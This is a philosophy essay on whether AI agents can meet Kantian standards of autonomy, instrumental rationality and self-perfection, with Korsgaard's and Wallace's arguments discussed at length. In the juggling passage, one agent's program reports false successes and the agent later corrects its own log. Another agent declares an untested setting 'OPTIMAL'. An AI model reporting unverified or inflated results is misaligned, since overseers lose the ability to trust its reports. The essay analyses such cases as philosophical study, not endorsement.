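Sahu (2021), in *The Kantian Notion of Freedom and Autonomy of Artificial Agency*, argues that Kant's account of autonomy helps the case for autonomous machines because it requires rationality but not phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. If engineers could build a rational machine, perhaps by programming it with the categorical imperative, Kant would have little ground for denying it autonomy. Sahu still denies that such a machine would be autonomous, arguing that autonomy also requires phenomenal consciousness and that only living organisms can have it. Sahu considers this a better objection than any that Kant's own theory provides.

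The restriction to living organisms needs more support than Sahu gives it. Sahu appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves as we do but experiences nothing. The zombie illustrates how such a being could be possible, but it doesn't show that every machine lacks experience. It is also unclear what experience would add to Kant's account. Feeling pain doesn't make an animal autonomous, and Sahu doesn't explain why a being that could recognise the moral law and act on it would need feelings to govern itself.

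In a footnote, Sahu raises a more Kantian objection, that a machine can't choose to do otherwise because it is a product of human intelligence. An agent that draws its goals at random could do otherwise in one sense, since another draw could have produced another goal. Sahu must mean that doing otherwise has to be up to the agent's will. But Sahu also reads Kant as placing autonomy in a realm we can't know. On that reading, nobody could observe that people have this power or that machines lack it.

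Researchers could still learn something about the deliberative standpoint from experiments. They could restore Eko to the moment before it took up bowling and run it again with a hundred different seeds. If it took up a different project almost every time and always gave a confident reason, its reasons probably wouldn't explain why it chose one project over the others. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because a person with several equally good options might also have a reason for whichever one she took.

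A better experiment would vary the agent's reasons. The researchers could add a note saying that the cubes were about to disappear, and in other runs change only the order in which the interface lists the objects. An agent that reconsidered its plans after the note but ignored the list order would be responding to reasons. Molinaro and colleagues found models that favoured the first potion on the list, and these would do badly when the order changed.

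Passing the test would be evidence that an agent responds to reasons, which is most of what compatibilists require for freedom. It wouldn't prove that the agent regards its choice as open, since training on human writing might produce the same pattern in an agent that doesn't. It would be no evidence of transcendental freedom. Kant says that freedom is not a concept we get from experience (4:455), so no experiment could detect it in a person either.

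## The authority of taking the means to one's ends

Instrumental rationality seems much easier for a machine to have than transcendental freedom. The instrumental principle requires an agent to take the necessary means to its ends or give up those ends. A system that sets a goal, works out what the goal requires and then does it appears to satisfy this principle. But a thing can behave as a principle requires even if the principle doesn't apply to it. For example, water takes the steepest way down a hill, but it wouldn't be irrational if it took another.

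### Willing an end and wanting one

Kant says that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power (4:417). He calls this analytic, meaning that the idea of willing an end already contains the idea of willing the means. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains that to will an end is to set yourself to cause it, and that you cause things by using means. You can want an end without setting yourself to cause it. Nadia might spend years wanting to run a marathon and do nothing about it without being irrational. But if she decides to run one in the spring, knows that she has to train before work, and stays in bed every morning, she is making a mistake.

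There are two ways to describe her mistake. On the first, her decision gave her a reason to train, which she is ignoring. On the second, she has no such reason, but her attitudes don't fit together, and she can fix this by training or by giving up the marathon. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (Wallace, 2001) defends the second reading, using an idea from John Broome. If you believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, it doesn't follow that you ought to believe the match is off, because you may have no good grounds for thinking it is raining. In that case, you should drop that belief instead.

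The choice between these readings matters most when the end is bad. In *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, Kong (2012) discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone. On the first reading, his resolution gives him a reason to load his gun, while on the second he can fully satisfy the principle by calling off the murder.

### Korsgaard's argument that the principle can't stand alone

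Many philosophers accept the instrumental principle but doubt that reason requires anything else. The most influential argument against this position is in Korsgaard's (2008) *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997.

1. A norm can guide me only if I could violate it.
2. Suppose that my end is whatever I want most, and that what I do shows what I want most.
3. Then anything I do serves my end, so I can't violate the instrumental principle, and it can't guide me.
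4. So my end must be something that my conduct can fall short of.
5. My end can have a claim on me when I am about to do something else only if I take myself to have a reason to pursue it. To will an end is to commit myself to it in this way.
6. So the instrumental principle depends on norms for adopting ends, and it can't be the only principle of practical reason.

If the supposition in the second step were true, Nadia's end each morning would be to stay in bed, and she would achieve it perfectly.

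*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a paper defending Kant's original view, quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that hypothetical imperatives can't exist without categorical ones, "or anyway" without principles that direct us to certain ends, "or anyway" without something that gives our ends normative status. Her argument supports at most the last and weakest of these three claims. Nadia, for example, may think that running a marathon is worthwhile, and so give it some normative status, without supposing that reason requires her to run or that there are any moral requirements.

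### Commitment without endorsement

Wallace rejects even the weakest version, because he thinks people can commit themselves to ends they see no reason to pursue. In a spiteful mood, I might resolve to burn all my roommate's books without believing it was good in any way. I could still fail to do it, for instance by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen. This case meets Korsgaard's condition that violation must be possible, but it involves no norm for adopting ends. So the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth.

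Weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgment, causes a related problem for Korsgaard. Weak-willed people can be very good at finding means to their ends. In one of Wallace's examples, someone decides at midnight, against his better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum, and tracks down the only shop in town that will sell it to him. If he had knowingly set out without money, he would have made a second mistake in addition to going at all. A principle that applied only to ends we endorse could not explain that second mistake.

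Korsgaard answers that a commitment has to survive temptation, and that to stick to an end I need a better reason than that I wanted it yesterday. She thinks even a "heroic existentialist", who sees nothing good in his end apart from his having chosen it, must treat that choice as a reason. Wallace replies that the book burner can remind himself of what he resolved to do without thinking that his resolution justifies it. People also carry on through inertia, as when they keep flipping through television channels after realising that nothing is on. Wallace grants that intentions we don't endorse are a poor basis for long-term plans. So an agent that endorsed nothing would probably not stay committed to anything for long, but the instrumental principle could still apply to it in the meantime.

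Wallace still has to explain why incoherence of this kind is irrational if the end has nothing to be said for it. He traces the requirement to our beliefs:

1. If I intend to do something, I believe that it is possible for me to do it.
2. I also believe that it is possible only if I intend to take the necessary means.
3. If I don't intend to take the means, and am minimally aware of my own mind, I believe that I don't.
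4. These three beliefs don't fit together, so I have to change one of my intentions.

One objection is that I could make my beliefs consistent by falsely believing that I intend to take the means. Wallace answers that people normally have easy access to their own intentions, so this mistake would itself be irrational. A second objection is that Nadia can tell herself every morning that the marathon is still possible because she may yet decide to train. Her beliefs seem to conflict only once she has run out of time, but she seems irrational well before then.

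### Instrumental norms without moral ones

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* offers a simpler explanation. Suppose I am determined to lose twenty pounds and can only do it by giving up chocolate. I can't consistently be determined to lose the weight but unwilling to give up chocolate. Since I still crave chocolate, I experience this necessity as a demand that I ought to meet. The demand disappears if I stop trying to lose weight. My own will produces it, and it would exist even if there were no moral norms.

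Korsgaard objects to deriving a reason from the mere fact that someone is going to pursue an end. The paper replies that I can have a "subjective" reason for pursuing an end, which may amount to no more than preferring it, even if I know I ought to do something else. This reply is unlikely to satisfy Korsgaard, who wants to know why a preference should have any authority. The coherence reading gives a better answer, because on that reading willing an end doesn't give me a reason to take the means.

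Kong also separates the two kinds of imperative. She thinks instrumental norms come from the standards of sound theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency. If willing any end already involved moral self-legislation, she argues, we could no longer use morality to criticise instrumental reasoning from outside. For example, we could no longer say that the Mafioso plans well but ought to stop.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts Korsgaard's point that a theory on which people's ends are whatever their behaviour reveals would be trivial. He compares it to the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that the sun obeys him but consults an almanac before ordering it to set. But Hubin's test for a norm is whether it is fixed independently of the behaviour it is supposed to govern, not whether it can be violated. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments,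 the subjects believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. A subject who refused to continue because he would not harm an innocent person was following a norm, although nothing he did could have harmed the supposed victim.

A follower of Hume can meet this test without Korsgaard's norms for ends. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she thinks this will bring about such a relationship, but only standing up to her mother would work. Because what Amelia values differs from what she does, she can go wrong by the standard of her own values.

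Korsgaard would say that this tacitly assumes a further norm, that people ought to pursue what they really value. Hubin responds with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is valid if it meets the criteria in a legal system's most basic rule, but that rule is itself neither valid nor invalid. Similarly, it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. For Hubin, to call an act rationally advisable is just to say that it stands in the right relation to what the agent values. Her deepest values are brute facts about her that need no rational support.

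This position is consistent, but it leaves the instrumental principle with little authority. Hubin says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against their reasons, in this sense of "reasons", and that anyone is free to find such reasons uninteresting. He has answered Korsgaard if she was asking only whether there can be a standard for judging choices of means without a standard for ends, but not if she was asking why anyone has to care about that standard.

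### Kant's mistake, according to Korsgaard

Korsgaard's 2024 paper argues that Kant was wrong about how hypothetical imperatives move us to act. Kant thought the categorical imperative needed a special defence because it is hard to see how pure reason could move us to act. He saw no such difficulty with hypothetical imperatives, apparently because he thought the desire for the end supplies the motive. Korsgaard replies that wanting to be healthy may make me want to exercise, but it gives me no reason to exercise unless I also will to be healthy. If I had a duty to stay healthy, I would have a reason to exercise even without wanting to be healthy.

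She also points out that the general requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to all rational beings, whatever they want, so it is not hypothetical. If it is puzzling how reason alone can move us to be moral, then it is just as puzzling how it can move us to be prudent or efficient.

Korsgaard derives both the instrumental and the categorical imperative from the nature of action, in which an agent makes something happen. Taking the means makes the action effective, and acting on a principle the agent has chosen for herself makes the action's effects her own. In the 1997 essay, the instrumental principle depended on norms for ends. Here the two imperatives have the same source, though Korsgaard adds that the instrumental one is a command only when both the end and the means are morally permissible, so it gives the Mafioso no reason to load his gun.

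Showing that the two imperatives are on an equal footing doesn't show that either binds us. Korsgaard accepts that we can doubt whether any principle of reason moves us, and that getting from self-chosen principles to moral ones takes a further argument. She also doesn't refute Wallace's main objection, that the man who buys the rum acts effectively and on a plan he chose without endorsing it.

### A planner that changes its target

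A program might play a treasure game by always following the plan with the highest expected reward. If it sets off to fetch a key worth 10 points, detects coins worth 15, and goes for the coins instead, it has made no mistake by its own standard. On the coherence reading, dropping an end is always one way to comply with the instrumental principle. On Korsgaard's view, the program never willed to get the key, because nothing in it would keep it pursuing the key once a higher reward was available. A person who gave up every project as soon as something more attractive came along would never violate the principle either, because she would never be committed to anything.

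Even if the program's real end is reward, and it gets less than it could because it overlooks a shorter route, that is a mistake about which means are best, like Amelia's mistake about her mother. An agent violates the instrumental principle when it keeps an end, recognises that the end requires a certain step, and still does not intend to take that step. The program cannot do this, because it carries out whichever plan scores highest. A fault that stopped it from moving would be a breakdown rather than a failure of will.

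Hubin's test gives a different result. The program's reward is fixed independently of what it does, and its behaviour adjusts to the reward, so the standard isn't trivial. It would be trivial if an observer worked out the reward from the program's behaviour. Kant's holy will also shows that an inability to violate a norm isn't always a defect. On Hubin's view, though, the program may not value anything. He agrees with Warren Quinn, who imagines a man with a strange disposition to turn on every radio he sees, that this disposition alone gives the man no reason to turn them on. Similarly, a tendency to fall asleep in meetings doesn't show that someone values sleeping there. A disposition to maximise a number doesn't seem to give the program a reason either.

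### The fifty-cycle juggling marathon

Agent 10, one of the island agents, is a better example of what looks like commitment. In its 22nd hour, it wrote a program to juggle two blocks by throwing each one straight up and catching it as it fell. The program reported ten perfect cycles, and the agent built a "Juggler's Monument" to celebrate. It then tried for fifty cycles, and the program reported that all fifty had succeeded in 2.4 seconds.

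A thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the discrepancy and worked out that its program had been grabbing each block again within about 80 milliseconds, before the block was out of reach. Only the first cycle was real, and the other 49 were what the agent called "feint" catches. It tried again with a pause of 1.4 seconds between cycles and failed on the second cycle. With a pause of 2.4 seconds, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then added a correction to its log and rewrote its juggling instructions.

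The agent treated juggling as something its own counter could get wrong, and Korsgaard's fourth step requires this possibility of error. If the agent's end had been whatever its program counted as a success, there would have been nothing to correct. Until the agent noticed the problem, it had only made a factual mistake about the means. After that, the instrumental principle required it to find a better method or give up the end. It found a better method, though it also settled for ten cycles instead of fifty.

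There are reasons to be cautious about this episode. Cloos and colleagues chose it as a stark example. The persona file describes the agent as hating to act blindly, and the underlying software is a coding assistant, whose routine work includes catching tests that pass for the wrong reason. The agents were also not always so strict. Agent 1 tried throwing blocks at various moments during a jump and declared a delay of 0.10 seconds "OPTIMAL", although it had not tested any shorter delay.

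Researchers could look for stronger evidence by making the agent lose something when it keeps the standard. For example, they could supply extra cubes for as long as a juggling record stood, and see whether the agent still cancelled a false record. They could also leave the elapsed time out of the program's report, so that the agent would find the error only if it looked for it. If the agent checked its work only when the report contained something obviously odd, it would probably be repeating a familiar debugging routine.

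A second experiment could use the difference between willing and wanting. In some runs, the agent's notes would record a decision to build a bridge, and in others only that a bridge would be nice to have. The agent would then learn that any bridge requires an hour of tedious sorting. If the instrumental principle applies to the agent, it should respond to the decision by either doing the sorting or canceling the project, while the wish could stay in its notes indefinitely. An agent that only imitates commitment might do neither and keep describing the bridge as its great project. To rule out obedience to written notes, the researchers should repeat the test with decisions that the agent reached itself.

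They would also need to check whether the agent's stated plans predict what it does. Wallace assumes that agents know their own intentions, but a language model may not.

An agent could pass all these tests and still not be committed in Korsgaard's sense. Like Kant's thinking automaton, it might have thoughts that follow a rational sequence only because of some outside cause. Korsgaard thinks people can't rule this out by introspection even in their own case, since all they observe is one thought following another.

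## The duty of self-perfection and competence-driven learning

Taking the means to one's ends requires skill, and Kant thinks people have a duty to themselves to acquire skills before they know which ends they will need them for. An agent whose designers reward it for becoming more competent also appears to acquire skills in advance. Whether it does what Kant asks of people depends on why he thinks they have this duty.

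### Rusting talents

In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a man with a useful talent who is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than develop it (4:423). His maxim passes part of the universal-law test, because a world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist. But Kant says the man can't *will* such a world. As a rational being, he necessarily wills the development of all his capacities, because they are useful and "given" to him for all sorts of possible purposes.

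Kant returns to the example at 4:430 and asks whether the man treats humanity in his own person as an end. Neglecting his talents doesn't destroy his humanity. But humanity includes predispositions to greater perfection, which Kant says belong to "the end of nature", and the man does nothing to advance that end.

Kant uses the South Sea Islanders as his example of people who let their talents rust. *Kant's Four Examples* (Mensch, 2024) connects this remark with the travel books that followed Captain Cook's voyages and finds similar remarks elsewhere in Kant's work. In a review published the same year as the remark, Kant asked whether happy sheep and cattle might have populated Tahiti just as well as its happy inhabitants. Mensch argues that Kant regularly used racist portraits of non-Europeans as moral warnings. Kant was also wrong about the islanders' talents, since Polynesian sailors crossed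 thousands of kilometres of open ocean without instruments. Anyone who applies the duty of self-perfection to other people should therefore be slow to conclude that they have no skills.

### Two kinds of perfection

Kant gives a fuller account in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he separates natural from moral perfection. Natural perfection is the development of one's powers, which he divides into powers of spirit, mind and body (6:445). The powers of spirit work from reason alone, as in mathematics and logic. The powers of mind, such as memory and imagination, draw on experience. The body needs exercise because without it a person couldn't carry out her ends.

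People owe it to themselves to develop their powers because they can set ends. Kant says that a person should raise himself out of his animal nature so that he may be "worthy of the humanity that dwells in him" (6:387). The duty doesn't rest on pleasure or usefulness. Kant allows that people might be better off with simple needs and few skills, as Rousseau had suggested, but thinks they would still have to develop their powers (6:445). Kahn points out a difference from the *Groundwork*, where Kant seems to count our capacities for greater perfection as part of humanity. In the later book, developing talents makes a person worthy of humanity rather than promoting it.

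Moral perfection is doing one's duty because it is one's duty. Kant thinks nobody can see into her own heart well enough to be sure she has done this even once. Some people mistake their timidity for virtue, and others have led blameless lives only because they were lucky to escape temptation. So the moral law commands people to strive for a pure motive but doesn't require them to be certain they have one.

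Both duties are imperfect, meaning they require a person to adopt an end but don't fix how much she must do for it. No principle determines how far she must develop a talent, and she may choose which talents to develop according to the kind of life she wants to lead. Taylor (2005), in *Kantian Personal Autonomy*, argues that this latitude allows for something like the modern ideal of being the author of one's own life.

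This latitude is limited, because Kant says that an imperfect duty doesn't permit exceptions to the maxim, but only lets one duty limit another, as when love for one's parents limits love for one's neighbours in general (6:390). A woman who gives up the violin to nurse her father hasn't abandoned the end of developing her powers. Someone who does little about that end only lacks merit, unless they make it a principle to do nothing, which is a vice.

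### How an end can be a duty

Kant holds that morality can require a person to have an end, because although nobody can force an end on someone else, people can constrain themselves. He describes a man who refuses to give up a pleasure however much it harms him, but gives it up at once, though reluctantly, when he sees that it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant thinks the man shows his freedom most clearly in giving it up for this reason.

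This shows at most that such duties are possible. Kant's argument that there are some (6:385) runs roughly as follows:

1. Every free action has an end.
2. If no end were a duty in itself, every end would be valid only as a means to some other end.
3. Reason could then command actions only on the condition that someone wanted something else.
4. But there is a categorical imperative.
5. So some ends are duties in themselves.

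The second step is doubtful, because people play chess for its own sake without having a duty to play it. Morality might also restrict only how people pursue their ends, not which ends they choose, which is how Kant thinks the law of the state works.

The Kant scholar Barbara Herman develops a more promising argument in *Obligatory Ends*:

1. Some powers come with a standard for using them. A teacher's power to give grades is a power to grade by merit, and if she gives a high grade for a bribe, she exercises that power but misuses it.
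2. The will is a power of this kind, and its standard is correctness in acting for reasons.
3. So anyone who has a will has the end of willing correctly, whether or not she ever chose it.
4. People often will incorrectly, for example because they overlook something or wrongly think of themselves as exceptions.
5. So they must take the means to willing correctly, which include developing and protecting their powers of imagination, deliberation and self-control.

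Herman agrees that it would be absurd to meet a friend for lunch in order to improve one's rational abilities. People go for the company. The obligatory end of self-perfection explains why company is worth pursuing, since a life without pleasure makes it harder to think well. It is a standard for choosing other ends, and nobody has to maximise it. She thinks that in decent conditions, ordinary work and play meet most of the duty's requirements. She therefore partly blames institutions for stunted abilities, and says that employers ought not to offer callous or mindlessly repetitive work. Moral self-perfection is more demanding, because a society can hide the wrongs its members take part in.

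Herman's argument supports less than Kant wanted. It gives people a reason to improve their judgment, but someone can have excellent judgment without being able to swim or play the piano. Herman could answer that people acquire judgment by practising particular skills. If so, it may not matter much which skills they practise, which fits the latitude Kant allows.

### Competence as a duty and as a reward

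MAGELLAN practises the goals on which its competence is changing, which improves something like natural perfection. It has no counterpart to moral perfection, and adding one would be difficult because a program can compute its progress only on something it can score. Kant thinks that people can't reliably judge the purity of even their own motives. Engineers could reward behaviour that conforms to duty, but they would also be rewarding agents like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest.

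Kant also says that a person's perfection must result from what she does, not from what nature gave her. He denies that anyone could have a duty to perfect someone else, because a person's perfection lies in setting her own ends by her own idea of duty, which nobody can do for her. Engineers can raise an agent's success rate, but they can't make the agent perfect in this sense.

MAGELLAN's practice conforms to the duty only by accident, because the program develops its abilities only where doing so coincides with measured change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people who do their duty for the sake of happiness alone.

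Kant denies that people have a duty to pursue their own happiness because they can't help wanting it. A duty is a constraint, and a being that inevitably wills an end doesn't have to be constrained to pursue it. By the same reasoning, an agent built always to seek competence would have no duty to seek it, even if it were more reliable than any human being.

A person can choose which talents to develop based on the life she wants. MAGELLAN's practice varies a great deal as its estimates change, but it has no conception of a life that some skills would suit better than others.

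Finally, Kant subordinates skill to morality. Someone who has studied chemistry for years may not use that knowledge to poison anyone. If MAGELLAN's designers had included deceiving people among its goals, the program would have practised deception whenever its success rate at deceiving was changing. The designers could ban such goals, but the program would then avoid deception only because it was missing from the list.

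### Six weeks without progress

Suppose Leila, a nurse, is learning sign language because several of her patients are deaf. After a quick start, she understands 40% of a test conversation, and six weeks later she still understands 40%. In those six weeks, her success at juggling rises from 30% to 50%, while her typing stays at 95%. She has ten hours a week for practice.

If she followed MAGELLAN's rule, with a fifth of her practice distributed at random, she would juggle for 8 hours and 40 minutes a week and spend 40 minutes each on sign language and typing. In MAGELLAN's test with 25,000 goals, the random draws would eventually have picked any particular goal only about once in 125,000 attempts, so a goal that had stopped yielding progress might hardly ever be tried again.

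The rule is reasonable because a lack of progress often means that a goal is impossible, and Leila also has to consider whether she has reached her limit. But she can consider things the rule leaves out. Her teacher may tell her that many students stall at this stage. She also knows that her patients will still need to talk to her next month, whereas the formula has no term for how much a skill matters.

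The duty of self-perfection doesn't by itself require Leila to continue. She could develop some other ability, and her patients' needs bear more directly on her duty to help others. She might reasonably stop because her father is ill or because the hospital has hired an interpreter. But if she stops only because practice no longer feels rewarding, and would drop any skill for the same reason, she is acting on a maxim that the duty rules out, because it makes developing her powers conditional on a reward. Leila and the learning agent might both drop sign language, but only Leila could have done so for a reason that respects the duty.

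A designer could object that persistence is easy to reward too. Suppose she adds an importance bonus to the learning progress on each skill, 0.60 for sign language and zero for the others. The learning progress on juggling is 0.20, so sign language now gets three-quarters of the practice that isn't random. With its share of the random practice, that comes to 6 hours and 40 minutes a week. This agent would persist through a plateau longer than most people do.

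The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks machines differ from people under the duty because machines give up easily. It doesn't show that the new agent acts from duty, since the agent would neglect sign language again if the designer set the bonus to zero. A better candidate could revise the bonus for a reason, for instance by lowering it because the last deaf patient had gone home.

The island agents are harder to classify because they gained skills that no one rewarded during their thirty hours. In some runs, researchers could tell an agent that a throw it was struggling to learn would never be useful again. In others, they could remove only the lines describing it as an eager learner. If the agent gave up the throw after the first change but not after the second, that would be some evidence that it had been practising for a reason. But the reason might be usefulness, and Kant refuses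 to base the duty on that.

### Does the duty depend on nature's purposes?

Today it is hard to accept Kant's claims that our capacities are "given" to us for various purposes and that nature has an end for humanity. If a talent for music evolved without a purpose, neglecting it frustrates no purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* notes that many of Kant's arguments about duties to oneself appeal to natural law in this way, including his condemnation of gay sex as "unnatural". Readers who reject that argument should be suspicious of the same reasoning when it supports a more attractive conclusion. People also have a natural capacity for cruelty, which nobody thinks they ought to develop.

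One can try to rebuild the argument without nature's purposes. Anyone who sets ends will need abilities to achieve them, and she can't foresee all her future ends, so she should want abilities that serve many of them. Kant suggests this when he tells people to cultivate their faculties for whatever ends they may meet, "uncertain which of them may become thy own" (6:392). But a contented idler could limit his ends to those he can already achieve, and would then need no new abilities. Kant would tell him that he is unworthy of his power to set ends. The idler can reply that he uses this power every day, when he decides whether to swim or play cards, and Kant doesn't explain why using it is not enough.

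In *Self-Improvement*, Johnson (2011) rejects the arguments from universal law and from the value of humanity, but still defends the duty on broadly Kantian grounds. In his view, agents who respected themselves and others would, under the right circumstances, accept a principle of self-improvement. In *Self-development as an imperfect duty*, he had asked whether people who neglect their abilities are worse than imprudent, and whether they fail themselves or only others. An account based on self-respect can explain how they might fail themselves without assuming that their abilities have natural purposes.

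The account works well for a girl who leaves school because she has come to believe that people like her don't deserve an education. It is less convincing for the idler, who may have a sound opinion of his abilities and simply prefer playing cards. Johnson needs a reason to think the idler would accept the principle if he respected himself. If the right circumstances are ones in which people already want to improve themselves, the argument assumes its conclusion. Otherwise, some self-respecting people might prefer a principle that leaves everyone free to stay as they are. Johnson's approach gives the duty a better foundation than nature's purposes do, but it supports Kant's broad duty less clearly than it supports a duty not to neglect oneself out of a lack of self-respect.

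### Letting yourself off

Johnson adds that his agents would leave it up to each person to be the one to whom she owes the duty. But many philosophers doubt that anyone can owe herself anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the best-known version of their argument, which Marcus Singer published in 1959:

1. If I have a duty to someone, that person has a right against me.
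2. Anyone who has a right against me can give it up and release me from my duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.
4. So nobody has duties to herself.

Kant had raised the same problem (6:417). His solution was that "I" has two senses, one for the free being who imposes the duty and another for the natural being who is under it.

Most Kantians today answer Singer by denying that all duties work like debts. You can excuse me from repaying five dollars, but not from caring about you for the right reasons, because you can't stop mattering at will. Similarly, if the duty of self-perfection rests on my capacity to set ends, I can't cancel it by waiving a claim. Critics reply that something nobody can claim, waive or enforce is hardly a duty. This dispute is partly about the word "duty", since even an unenforceable requirement could make it wrong to neglect oneself.

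Other philosophers deny the third premise. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues that a duty can bind me even though I could waive it now. In one of his examples, Francis, a passionate painter, destroys his finished masterpiece because his older brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the painting had been enough to release him from his duty, he would have had no reason to spare it, and his self-blame would make no sense. A natural explanation is that he gave in to his brother without releasing himself from the duty.

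Both replies may be right about different parts of self-perfection. Leila can release herself from her plan to learn sign language by deciding, after proper thought, to learn something else, but not by skipping a lesson because she feels discouraged. But her general duty to develop her powers doesn't depend on any plan she made.

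## Korsgaard on practical identity and self-constitution

Leila has a reason to learn sign language because she is a nurse and some of her patients are deaf. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argues that all our reasons depend in this way on how we think of ourselves. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she adds that a person becomes an agent only by acting on principles that unify her. If Korsgaard is right, choosing goals can't by itself make an agent self-governing, because a choice has to meet certain conditions before it counts as the agent's own.

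### Reasons and practical identities

According to Korsgaard, an animal's desires move it without its thinking about them, but people can think about the desires themselves. Once I notice that I want to stay in bed, I can ask whether that is a reason to stay there. If I decide that I may act on the desire, I have endorsed it. Korsgaard calls this test reflective endorsement, and she holds that to have a reason is to have an impulse that passes it.

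The test needs a standard, and I can always ask why I should accept it. Korsgaard thinks this questioning ends with a person's practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have a jumble of these, such as parent, citizen, friend or member of a religion. Leila's identity as a nurse gives her reasons to do some things and obliges her not to do others, such as gossiping about her patients. People who refuse to do something because they couldn't live with themselves afterwards are appealing to such an identity.

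A true description of a person is part of her practical identity only if she values herself under that description. Leila may also be left-handed, but this isn't part of her practical identity unless she values herself as a left-handed person. A colleague who sees nursing only as a way to pay the rent has the same job as Leila without having the same practical identity.

So far, nothing in the argument requires anyone to be moral. An egoist values himself as the steward of his own interests, and a gangster might value himself as a loyal member of his gang. Korsgaard admits this, and she separates two principles that Kant treats as one. In her usage, the categorical imperative requires only that people act on maxims they can will as laws, and it leaves open whom those laws cover. The moral law requires maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation.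 She tries to get from the first to the second by way of the value of humanity:

1. A reflective being can't act without reasons.
2. It has reasons only if some practical identity has authority for it.
3. Particular identities are optional, since Leila could leave nursing. But her need to have some practical identity is not, because it comes from her being human, which here means being a reflective animal that needs reasons.
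4. If she asks whether it matters that such animals live up to their identities, she has to say yes, or she will have no reason to do anything.
5. So she must value her own humanity, whatever else she values.

The fourth step seems to confuse a condition of valuing things with the source of their value. I need light to read a novel, but I don't have to think that the light makes the novel good. Leila could likewise accept that she needs some identity to act and still think that nursing matters because of the patients. Korsgaard would answer that this treats the patients' importance as a fact we simply discover, and that we can ask why any such fact should move us. So the argument depends on rejecting realism about value, which a realist such as W. D. Ross would not have done.

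### Becoming one agent

*Self-Constitution* starts from a different question: what makes a movement somebody's action? If Leila's arm jerks in her sleep, her muscles moved it, but if she raises it to make the sign for "pain", she moved it. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two accounts of this difference. On the "Combat Model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are rival forces fighting for control. On the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the parts of a state. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a review of the 2009 book, illustrates the second model with a demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. A Canadian pundit who makes the demand is only giving his opinion, but if the foreign minister makes it, Canada has made it, because the constitution gives her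 that role.

Korsgaard derives both of Kant's imperatives from this picture of action, as she does in her 2024 paper. She argues that the categorical imperative follows from the condition that you, rather than some force at work in you, must cause the action. She supports this claim with what she calls the argument against particularistic willing.

Suppose Marco wants to go on watching a film but also wants to ring his sister, who has had bad news, and he rings her. His choice would be particularistic if it held for this occasion only and committed him to nothing in any other case, however similar. The argument that nobody can will in this way runs roughly as follows:

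1. When Marco deliberates, he regards himself as choosing between his desires, not as a spectator waiting to see which one wins.
2. So something must count as Marco besides the desire he acts on.
3. That can only be the principle on which he chooses, such as comforting people he loves when they are in trouble, and this principle covers other occasions too.
4. A particularistic choice involves no principle. It amounts to "I will act on this desire now."
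5. So nothing would distinguish a particularistic willer from whichever desire was winning. There would be only "a mere heap" of impulses, and no agent.
6. So anyone who wills anything must will it on a principle that also holds in relevantly similar cases.

Marco's principle doesn't commit him to ringing his sister whatever happens. Korsgaard calls such principles "provisionally universal" because he can revise them when he meets a case he hadn't thought of, for instance if his sister has just fallen asleep. The principle doesn't have to be admirable either. Someone who always does what he feels like, on the ground that he feels like it, has a universal principle, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

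*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* questions the third step with Harry Frankfurt's case of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but can't sign the papers when the time comes. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. The decision expresses who she is, and it would be odd to say that she wasn't acting, yet she seems to have no general principle. She needn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should do it again with another child.

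Korsgaard could reply that the woman does have a practical identity, as this child's mother, and that keeping the child today commits her to feeding it tomorrow. This seems right, and it preserves the claim that a will must extend beyond the present moment. But a commitment to one child is not a law for everyone in similar circumstances, so the argument probably establishes less universality than its conclusion states.

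Even the weaker conclusion, that there is no agent without a principle, would mean that nobody can become self-governing by first choosing some goals. An end is a person's own when she wills it on a principle that she can endorse as a whole person, not one that reflects only the desire that suggested the end. Korsgaard takes an example from Plato about borrowed weapons. One man keeps his own weapon because he wants it for himself. Another refuses to return yours because he wants it for himself, and a third refuses to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The first two have the same purpose, and the last two do the same thing, but only the second man's maxim is bad. It is bad because of how the act and the purpose fit together, which a list of the men's goals would not show.

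### Do goal generators act as animals do?

MAGELLAN is not a particularistic willer either, because it applies the same rule every time it draws a goal. It can't endorse or reject that rule, but Korsgaard doesn't think a creature needs that ability to act. In her view, animals also act, although instinct supplies their principles.

*The Activity of Reason* (2009) explains how instinct unifies an animal without reasoning. A fox perceives a rabbit as something to be eaten and a wolf as something to be avoided, so it doesn't have to decide how to respond to a neutral object. Korsgaard argues that perception could hardly have helped the simple animals in which it first evolved unless it guided their actions. People have lost this guidance, because once we notice our impulses as impulses, they come to us unordered, and we have to put them in order and unify ourselves by reasoning.

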